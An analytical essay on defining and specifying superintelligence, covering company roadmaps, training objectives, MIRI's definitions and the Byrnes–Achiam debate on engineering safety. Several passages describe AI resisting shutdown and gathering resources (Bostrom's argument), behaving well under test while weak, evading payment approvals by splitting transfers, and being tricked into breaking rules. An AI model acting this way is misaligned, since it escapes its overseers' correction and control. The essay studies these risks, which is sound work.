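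In practice OpenAI works toward other goals. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term "hugely overloaded". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to define an automated AI researcher and aim for that by March 2028. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists the automated researcher as the first of three goals. The other two, which have no dates, are faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

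Meta defined superintelligence in 2025 as AI that teaches itself and surpasses human cognition, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg touts the potential of "personal superintelligence"*. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go and surpassed every human at it, so the definition depends on how much of human cognition a system has to surpass. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg makes several promises that outsiders could check, at least in part:

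- free versions that billions of people can use
- a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information
- new open-source models "soon"
- a board of directors with the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them

None of these depends on whether the product is a superintelligence. The essay's most exact commitment is that by 2030 Meta's data centres will restore more water than they use.

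Zuckerberg also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta will have solved alignment with individuals' interests, since people won't adopt agents they distrust. He treats adoption as the acceptance test for alignment, but it is a poor test because people have adopted cigarettes and many other products that harmed them, and they will find it even harder to judge an agent that knows far more than they do.

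Microsoft's approach is closest to engineering practice. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, writes that the company is not building "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence". He wants systems for particular domains, with limits on their autonomy. Within a few years, he expects medical systems to perform at expert level across the full range of diagnosis and to plan and predict in working clinics. A hospital could turn that into requirements. But a system that matches experts in one field has neither the breadth nor the margin over humans that Bostrom's definition requires, so Microsoft has made the goal more precise partly by choosing an easier one.

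Suleyman's evidence is MAI-DxO, a system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He writes that doctors solve about 20% at most, but he also puts experts' pass rate in the low single digits. The system did far better than either figure, though on written cases rather than patients. Suleyman also predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, but he gives no price, and this might happen without AI. He asks who should assess whether people are about to lose control of such systems, but doesn't answer.

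### How training takes the place of a specification

These companies can work without a specification because engineers can build a machine-learning system without writing down the rules it follows. A bank's programmer can write down the rule for compound interest, but nobody can write down a rule for producing good answers to legal questions, so engineers supply examples and a way of scoring answers, and let an algorithm search for a model that scores well.

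For a language model, the examples are a vast collection of text. The model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. An *objective function* then penalises it according to the probability it gave to the word that did come next:

loss = −log₂(probability of the actual next word)

If the model gave that word a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits, and if it gave 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. Real models use word fragments, but the principle is the same. The training algorithm slightly changes the model's internal numbers in whichever direction lowers the average loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody gives the model a definition of a sound legal argument, and it learns whatever regularities in the text help it to predict.

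Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a *reward signal*, a score for each attempt. For programming, the score might be the share of automatic checks that the code passes. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, developers decide which changes to keep by running *evaluations*, tests that they try to exclude from the training data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a routine in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, test the idea at scale, look for bugs and misaligned behaviour, and put the winning ideas into a main training run.

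The loss is more exact than most written requirements, since anyone with the model and the text can calculate it. It can serve as a design target because it ranks any two models without needing a defined endpoint. This makes it easy to verify that a model has met a given loss, but it is hard to validate that the model does what people want. The developer assumes that a lower loss or a higher reward brings more of what people want, and each evaluation that supports this assumption is another proxy.

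### The chess machine

Computer chess shows how such an assumption can fail. *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts the history. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 I. J. Good, who had defined the ultraintelligent machine eleven years earlier, wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of building one.

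The reasoning was sensible. People who play chess well plan ahead, learn from experience and judge unclear positions, and they use the same abilities elsewhere, so a machine that played as well would presumably need those abilities too. Chess is also easy to score, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

Deep Blue met the measured objective in 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its designers had tuned for chess, methods that would not have helped it read a contract. About fifteen years after machines had overtaken the best players, MIRI judged that AGI still seemed several decades away. Chess skill had been a fair sign of wider ability in people, but not in a machine that reached the same skill by a different method. Newell and his colleagues had written that a device might play superbly by methods as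 different from a person's as a wheel is from a leg, and explain little about human thought, but they saw no such device in prospect.

Deep Blue's engineers had a clear goal, to win at chess, and they achieved it. The mistake was to assume that a machine that could do this would also be generally intelligent, which nobody could test until such a machine existed.

### MIRI's case for rough definitions

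MIRI told the chess story while defending work on AGI against some eminent researchers' charge that the term is too ill-defined to discuss. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, who declined to predict human-level AI because he did not consider the notion meaningful.

MIRI replied that people often do useful work on things they can't yet define, and gave numbers and self-driving cars as examples. Mathematicians had proved theorems about numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone defined "number" rigorously. MIRI's own working definition of general intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly, achieving goals in many different areas without using too many resources. This definition is rough, but it excludes MIRI's hypothetical "Kludge AI", made by joining the best narrow programs together,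 because that system would be superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and unable to carry what it learns from one to another.

MIRI also listed four candidate tests, in what looked like increasing order of difficulty:

| Test | What the machine must do | What a tester would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, Loebner Prize version | Convince half the judges that it is human in 30 minutes of free conversation, and interpret sound and pictures | The exact conditions, which were to stay open until a program won a smaller prize |
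| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar American house | How many houses, and how many failures to allow |
| Robot college student test | Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree | Which university and which subject |
| Employment test | Be able to do economically important jobs | Which jobs, and how to examine each one |

MIRI leaned towards the employment test, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. To make the test usable, MIRI suggested a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this was a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass all the exams on a long list.

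MIRI treated all four tests as provisional. It noted that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car like Google's as proof of AGI, without foreseeing that Google would first map almost every road in high precision. MIRI expected to choose a new working definition within about twenty years, as AGI drew nearer.

MIRI defended a vague definition when it thought the goal was decades off, and it meant to sharpen the definition along the way, so its argument gives today's companies only limited support. SSI now calls superintelligence "within reach", and Zuckerberg expects people to be using it in the next few years. If they are right, then by MIRI's reasoning they should be choosing their tests now. One of the old tests may no longer be useful, since Suleyman writes that AI effectively passed the Turing test with hardly any acknowledgement. The example of the self-driving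 car also supports vagueness only in the early stages. Engineers began with a rough idea of such a car, but they write down the roads and conditions it can handle before they let it carry passengers without a driver.

### Recognising superintelligence afterwards

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that there will be a distinct moment for a definition to identify. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he predicts that AGI may be recognised only in retrospect, as recessions are. AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. Industries also differ in how much error they tolerate and how tightly governments regulate them, so they will adopt AI at different speeds. Because there are also many developers in many countries, Barak expects continuous, uneven improvement with no clear steps.

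The comparison is apt. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. It could do so because it had a working definition of a recession and monthly government data on employment, income and output. Historians of AI would likewise need a working definition and regular records. Unless someone gives comparable tasks to successive systems and to people, and keeps the results, historians may be unable to work out a date.

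Deciding only in hindsight whether a system is superintelligent does little harm to a design target but is useless for a safety requirement. The US Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2007, over a year before the recession was officially announced, because it was watching for warning signs. Some researchers hope to build an expert AI scientist first, have it work out how to make AI safe, and only then release powerful systems. Barak similarly expects this to be too late, because companies will have put capable agents to work in high-stakes settings by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. The same essay still calls for detailed specifications that govern how AI systems behave.

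### A goal that nobody can miss

Critics object that without an acceptance test, no one can show that a goal hasn't been met, so it guides neither the people who design the system nor those who hold them to account. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the chipmaker AMD and the Santa Fe Institute, makes both complaints about AGI. He says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that because the goal is so poorly defined, there is "no roadmap for reaching it, nor reliable way to identify it". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also call the meaning of AGI "elusive and contested".

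Developers get guidance from the loss, the rewards and the evaluations, but none from the word "superintelligence", so the complaint about design is only half right. If one prototype is better at mathematics and another at nursing, the goal of superintelligence gives a team no more reason to prefer either one than the goal of good software would.

The complaint about accountability is stronger. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had already arrived. An expert replied that a recent breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems did not prove it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Neither could settle the matter, because no one had said beforehand what would count as proof. Similarly, SSI could run out of money, but its investors can't call it late because it has set no deadline.

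When companies have money at stake with each other, they do arrange for someone to decide whether a milestone has been reached. A 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI requires an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence*. The panel would still need a standard to apply.

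### OpenAI's research intern

Builders can answer that they don't need to test for the final goal if they can test for the steps towards it. OpenAI has tried this in public. In October 2025 it set two targets, an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, as The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported at the time. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first. Its descriptions of both changed along the way:

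| Date | The intern | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significantly accelerates human research | Fully autonomous; runs independent projects |
| March 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | Independently tackles complex problems |
| June 2026 | (not described) | AI "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision |

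The intern was a real target because it had a deadline and OpenAI could have missed it. The Decoder had published the "few days" standard six months before that deadline. The phrases "well-defined" and "under human direction" appeared in the announcement of success. They may only spell out what OpenAI had always meant, since interns work under direction, but they also make the target easier to hit.

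The definition also sets no required success rate. A system that succeeds at one multi-day task in ten and a system that succeeds at nine in ten both "can carry out" such tasks, in different senses. Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of computing a day, and the agents did 3.1 working days for each human working day. OpenAI also reported rising success rates, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself.

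OpenAI calls these measures hard to interpret and warns that the work hardest to automate will increasingly hold up the rest. If agents made 80% of research work ten times faster and left the other 20% unchanged, a project that took 100 days would take 28 (20 + 8), so research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents took no time at all, research would go only five times faster. A company could therefore meet its target for the intern and still fall well short of the faster research the intern was supposed to bring.

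Better measurement would fix much of this. OpenAI could publish the tasks and the pass mark in advance and let outsiders do the scoring. It would be harder to show that the steps lead to superintelligence. Newell and Good also had an intermediate target that anyone could check, chess, and they were wrong about where it led. An automated researcher is a more promising target than a chess program because it could help build its own successors, but that is a prediction about AI research, and no test of the researcher can confirm it.

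A company also can't use intermediate targets to decide when to stop. OpenAI has committed to slowing or halting work on systems that it can't make safe enough. It acted on this commitment in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI needed a description of the danger to do this, though it didn't have to decide first whether Astra was a superintelligence.

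## The view that superintelligence names a danger, not a product

Some people want the word "superintelligence" to name something to guard against, as OpenAI's description of dangerous cyberattack abilities did, rather than something to build. They can accept a definition too rough to build from, as long as it lets people see the danger in time. They care about the safety requirement and rarely need a design target or an acceptance test.

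### Enough ability to be dangerous

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did much to spread this use of the word. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, calls the book highly influential in promoting the idea that systems more capable than people might take over the world and destroy humanity. Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal, however strange.
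2. Whatever its goal, it will usually have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. With enough ability, it could do both in spite of human opposition.
4. So a system with enough ability and the wrong goal would be a catastrophe.

The argument refers to ability only in its third step, and only as "enough" ability. It works wherever that level lies, even without a way to rank systems that fall short of it. Similarly, an engineer can know that enough weight will bring down a bridge before working out how much, but a highway department needs the number to post a weight limit.

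Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, defends the lack of a neat definition. The article says of a program building a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star), "I don't care if you define it as 'intelligent' or not". It focuses instead on which mental abilities would let a system do which things in the world. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety plan work the same way, although they concern much smaller dangers.

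Some arguments about danger depend on a precise threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to national security. They describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI. A government following this policy has to decide how far a rival's project must have advanced to justify an attack. If two governments set different thresholds, one may attack a project that the other considered harmless.

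The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker have debated whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. Pinker said no, while Aaronson gave a qualified yes. He admitted that he couldn't state necessary and sufficient conditions for it, but said that an AI could do certain things that would convince him. That standard is reasonable for judging in hindsight, but as a warning it could come too late, because the act that convinces him might be the harmful one.

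### Predicting and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the most detailed recent definition of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, they use "superintelligence" only for a mind that far outperforms every person at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem". They exclude problems on which nobody could do much better than people already do.

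The exclusion solves the problem with the word "all" in I. J. Good's definition. *The Power of Intelligence* gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that people already do almost perfectly. It also argues that some things, such as the behaviour of a human brain, are hard to predict even with unlimited intelligence. A tester would have to know the limit on performance at each task before deciding which tasks count.

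Yudkowsky and Soares explain the two halves of the definition on the book's website, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Prediction is the easier half to measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is grey. If the score is the probability given to whatever happens, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while falsely claiming to be certain that the sky is blue scores 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. (The website gives the first figure as 0.64, which leaves out the second term.)

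The logarithmic loss formula that developers use to train language models solves the problem. It gives the honest forecast an average loss of 0.72 bits, a forecast of 99% an average loss of 1.34 bits, and a claim of certainty an infinite loss the first time it is wrong. The total loss is also the same whether the forecaster answers one combined question about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness or two questions in turn. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is roughly one good way to score predictions. That is true of any given question, but a tester who wants a single score for a system still has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts.

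Steering means acting to bring about a particular outcome, and its score depends on which outcome was intended. A drive that ends at the supermarket is a success if the driver wanted groceries and a failure if the driver wanted the emergency room. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anyone who pursues some outcomes over others without waste behaves as if they had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, which states how much each outcome is worth. Observing the world can reveal errors in the probabilities but not in the utility function.

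This matters for a safety requirement because more training should make a system's predictions more accurate without improving its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has a simple, ungameable test of how far a system is steering where people want it to go. Their definition therefore describes the danger without giving engineers a way to check for it.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses the book of "a linguistic sleight of hand" that builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The charge is too strong, since a system could be very good at steering and still steer exactly where its owner wants. But the definition does assume that a highly capable system will steer. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* argues that developers could make AI much better at predicting while keeping its steering weak. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that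 the best predictions take work. A physicist who wants to predict something new may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. A definition can't settle how much steering a given level of prediction requires, because that is an empirical question. The same is true of three questions that a review in Lawfare says the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

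### Smarter than any human, or smarter than humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares use more than one standard. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they say their concern is with machines "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". They then say that people might call an AI a superintelligence once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which doesn't require it to be smarter than humanity collectively.

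A system might outdo every individual at strategy, law and programming and still lose a conflict with a government that had thousands of specialists, control of the electricity supply and several months' warning. A less capable system might win if it ran as a million cooperating copies, or if nobody noticed what it was doing until it was too late. The ability needed to win therefore depends on the opposition as well as the system. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a safety requirement based on that level of ability needs an assumption about the world's defences, and the requirement can fail if those defences get worse, even if the system stays the same.

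Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, sets the standard much higher. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared the gap between superintelligence and people to the gap between an average person and a mouse or an ant, and said that "Einstein, but for everything" understates it. The comparison shows why people might be unable to resist such a system, but it is a poor threshold for warning of danger because a system could do enormous harm long before reaching that level.

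A threshold below superintelligence may also matter more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an intelligence explosion like the one Good described, and they write that nobody knows how capable the AI that starts it has to be. It might need to be smarter than a person, or many less capable systems running for a long time might be enough. If so, a safeguard that applies only to superintelligence would not cover the AI that starts the explosion. This further supports Kaindl and Ferdigg's advice to have the constraints ready beforehand.

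### Why outcomes are easier to specify than moves

In the 1960s the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of this. Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a greater intelligence runs into the same problem.

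Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. So programmers who build a machine that plays better than they do can't predict its every move. But Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and anyone could have predicted that it would beat an amateur.

Arbital illustrates how odd this state of knowledge is with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator estimates the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to do far worse. The spectator suspects that a surprising move by Deep Blue is clever, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

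The principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, so it doesn't cover tic-tac-toe. A reader of that page objects that a person could work out Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its program on paper. That is correct in principle, but a person who checked one position a minute without sleeping would need about 380 years to get through the 200 million positions Deep Blue examined in one second. Unpredictability is not a sign of superintelligence, either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system could surprise people by searching among options they find hard to think about, and still be less competent than they are.

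An engineer therefore can't specify a superhuman system by listing correct actions, but can specify results, such as winning at least 95 of 100 games against grandmasters. Chess suits such a requirement unusually well because everyone agrees on what a win is and Deep Blue's programmers chose the goal themselves, neither of which is true for a superhuman machine meant to run a business.

### The dispute between Achiam and Byrnes

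Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes ever made by a group of otherwise very smart people. In 2022 he added, "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification." He imagined hundreds of pages setting out "specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances" for each area of application. Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company disbanded it in early 2026.

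Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, quotes both of Achiam's remarks and disagrees with them at length in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026). He doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering, but from 2015 to 2021 he worked at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The table compares the practices he saw there with the case of an AI that founds and runs companies.

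| Practice | For a sensor or a bridge | For an AI that founds companies |
|---|---|---|
| Know exactly what it should do | Measure one quantity every few milliseconds, within set limits on noise and drift | Nobody knows what it should do on a given day |
| Know the conditions of use | Temperature, vibration, load, attack | A world that AI may have changed radically |
| Understand how it works | Models predict overall performance from the tolerances of the parts | Nobody has comparable models |
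| Test against that understanding | Measurements from many tests must match the models' predictions | Safe tests differ greatly from real use |
| Test at full scale | A realistic trial, where one is possible | The first real trial may allow no second attempt |
| Check every step of the work | Compare the code with the specification, and the specification with the need | There is no specification to compare with |
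| Support the work with people and organisations | Competent staff, and a study of every fault and near miss | AI companies lack the culture and the time, in Byrnes's view |

Byrnes imagines an AGI doing what Jeff Bezos did to make $250 billion. Nobody could have written a specification for Bezos when he founded Amazon in 1994, because it would have had to include how to run a cloud computing business, which Amazon's staff didn't invent until years later. An AGI in the same position would be valuable because its owner didn't know what it should do. It would use methods that don't exist yet, on tasks that nobody can now imagine, faster than people could follow.

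This resembles Gebru and Torres's argument, but Byrnes reaches a different conclusion. They want developers to build well-scoped systems instead. Byrnes expects someone to build the unscoped one, and thinks it will need all the rigour in the table, because only those practices give a new system a chance of working the first time in a very new situation. The solar probe's sensor had to work on its first trip to the Sun, and it did. Byrnes says an AGI's specification would presumably describe its motivation or disposition, and the tests would check that instead of its actions. He says he doesn't know how to write such a specification, and that nobody is close.

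Byrnes argues that the owner cannot avoid the problem by specifying only what the AGI must *not* do, such as break the law. A system that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system obeys the spirit instead, a single item, "Don't do bad things", would be enough.

The second half of the dilemma overlooks why people write rules down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse. More intelligence wouldn't settle which requests those are, because people disagree about what is bad. A long specification can help describe what people want, which is OpenAI's concern, but still leave unsolved Byrnes's problem of whether a system will comply with it.

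### Behaviour specifications at OpenAI and Anthropic

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that laboratories already write the kind of document Achiam asked for, and expand it as their models improve. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to it on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

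The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines that anyone can override. If a user asks for help with a bomb, a fixed safety rule overrides the request. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, the request overrides a weaker rule against abuse. For agents that act in the world, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance, such as avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the task. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", which follows INCOSE's advice to leave the design open. To measure how well each model complies, OpenAI uses test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible.

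This is a real specification in several ways, but it doesn't supply what Achiam wanted for a superintelligence. OpenAI describes it as containing rules, defaults and worked examples, but doesn't mention error tolerances. The company usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of what its models do, so it is writing for the next model or two. OpenAI says current models don't fully comply because training can't cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

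The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude itself, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for people. It runs to more than 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the document partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. The new text relies more on principles than on fixed rules, but Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

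The constitution comes closer to the specification of motivation that Byrnes had in mind. Anthropic uses it directly in training, to generate examples and to rank responses, but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Nobody can calculate how a paragraph about honesty will affect what a model does in a situation its training never covered, in the way that a bridge designer can calculate how a beam's thickness affects the load it will bear.

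### Specifying the unwanted outcomes

Another commenter on Byrnes's post recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In her System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the system states that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and ask how each command could cause a dangerous state by coming too early, too late, wrongly or not at all. They turn the answers into constraints. In the commenter's example, if lightning must never strike a device, "outside during a thunderstorm" is a state its designers should prevent.

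STPA could deal with part of the Bezos example, because the analysts don't have to know the business plan. Suppose the loss is that the AI empties the company's bank account. The dangerous state is that it can make large payments without approval, and the constraint might be that a person must approve any payment over $10,000. The analysts would then ask how this could fail. The AI might split a payment of $100,000 into eleven smaller ones, or the approver might face 400 requests a day and stop reading them. For each possible failure, the analysts would add another constraint that engineers can test.

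The method depends on analysts thinking of the dangerous states. Decades of fraud help them do this for a payment system, but they should expect to miss some dangerous states of a machine that is better than they are at finding unusual routes to a goal, for the reason Vinge gave. A different commenter proposed focusing on physical limits instead, such as a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can specify and test such a switch to a high standard, but it only helps if someone decides to use it in time and the AI isn't also running elsewhere.

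### Distribution shift

Another objection to Byrnes was that engineers don't need to make an entire autonomous company safe. They could aim for a 99.99% success rate on much narrower tasks, just as car makers build safe cars without solving every problem that cars cause for society. Byrnes compared this to a plan for a car that works on a warm, dry, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, but might work 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain.

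The problem is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. The earlier tester, who saw 30,000 flawless business letters before users asked about drug doses, faced a mild form of it. Byrnes distinguishes *reliability*, which is doing a particular thing consistently in a particular situation, from *robustness*, which is continuing to work when the situation changes. He accepts that language models can be very reliable but argues that they aren't robust, because despite years of work nobody has made one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

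Engineers handle distribution shift by understanding a system well enough to extrapolate. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler points out that nobody can rehearse a Mars landing on Mars. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its designers failed to anticipate something there, but they at least knew Mars's gravity and had a good idea of its atmosphere.

Byrnes thinks gradual progress would help less than one might hope. If scientists fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they learn little about it by testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful. The same point is central to a long exchange under *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, in which one participant compares AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. However slowly the dragon grows, what its keepers learned while it was harmless has to work the first time once it can burn the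 city. If two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, and the keepers see signs of twelve in advance and imagine six more, the other six will still surprise them.

A critic in the exchange answers that a difference in conditions isn't enough to predict failure, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who expects the tests to mislead has to say which difference matters and why. The critic accepts one possible answer, that the AI might be working against its testers. Such a system would have reason to behave well while it was too weak to win, so good test results would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was stronger. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training produces such systems, and depends little on how superintelligence is defined.

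Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested building a reliable system from unreliable parts, since a data centre would run many copies of an AI that could check each other. If each copy misbehaves once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, three copies will all misbehave together once in a billion times. If they share a flaw that shows up in the same situations, all three will still misbehave together once in 1,000 times. Copies of a single model are likely to share flaws, so engineers would need evidence of independence before relying on the one-in-a-billion figure.

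### Drexler's bounded services

Byrnes assumes that the dangerous machine is a single agent with an open-ended job. The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that many separate AI services could together provide superhuman performance across the whole range of useful tasks. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Each would have a defined task and limited time and resources, and would stop when it had finished.

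Together, the services could meet Bostrom's definition without any one of them having to pursue long-term goals in the world. An engineer could specify each service and test it on a sample of its actual work, as in the example of one hospital's discharge letters. Some services would be even easier to check. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentions an AI that is superhuman at mathematical proofs, which a computer can verify, and one that writes software inside a sealed environment. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* proposes a similar idea, in which AI that is superhuman at prediction but weak at steering would forecast which strategies for developing AI will produce which results.

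Drexler's approach is incomplete because nobody has specified the combination of services. A customer could connect services for market research, planning, programming and payments, and end up with something close to Byrnes's AGI Bezos, even though every service met its own specification. Ordinary faults also accumulate. If a job passes through 50 services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it succeeds only about 95% of the time. A bounded task, such as designing a pathogen, can also be dangerous in itself.

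Some people will want a general agent even if Drexler is right that they don't need one to get superhuman results. Byrnes sees an enormous financial incentive to build AI that can found, staff and run companies for years without supervision. A company that keeps a person in charge of connecting AI services may lose business to one that doesn't. So a rule that limited AI to bounded tasks would need enforcement, and the enforcers would have to define exactly what makes a task bounded.

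### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a three-part approach meant to give stronger assurance than testing. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or at least to bound the probability of harm.

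This is close to Zave and Jackson's relation. The world model takes the place of the domain knowledge and assumptions, the safety specification takes the place of the requirement, and the verifier checks that one follows from the other. This approach also offers a way around Vinge's problem. People can check a proof they could never have found, so they might approve a superhuman system's plan without being able to predict it.

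The parts are familiar for a narrow machine. Suppose a hospital wants software to control a drug pump. The world model describes how quickly the drug enters and leaves the blood, the safety specification sets a maximum concentration, and the verifier proves that the software never exceeds it. If the patient takes a second drug that slows the removal of the first, and the model omits this effect, the concentration rises above the limit even though the proof remains valid. The engineers would have reasoned correctly from a false assumption, as the designers of the plane at Warsaw did.

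An AI that runs companies needs a far larger world model, covering people, markets and the effects of inventions that don't exist yet. Its safety specification would have to define harm to people mathematically, and nobody has a definition that would satisfy most of the people it was meant to protect. AI systems might help write the world model and the specification, but people would still have to validate both.

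A weak world model also limits what the proof can guarantee. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important. The engineers can then promise only that the overall chance is no more than about one in 1,000. They could lower that figure only by finding out what the model leaves out, not by improving the proof.

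## Is there a single quantity in which a machine can exceed humans?

People who treat superintelligence as a danger don't need to add a system's abilities together, because they can ask whether it has enough ability to do harm. Anyone who says a machine is *more intelligent than people* has to add them somehow. Legg and Hutter's formula uses a weighted sum over environments, Hendrycks and colleagues use a percentage, and Genewein and colleagues place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum. Critics doubt that such a total measures anything. Bennett's ordering leaves most pairs of systems unranked, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that general intelligence exists at all.

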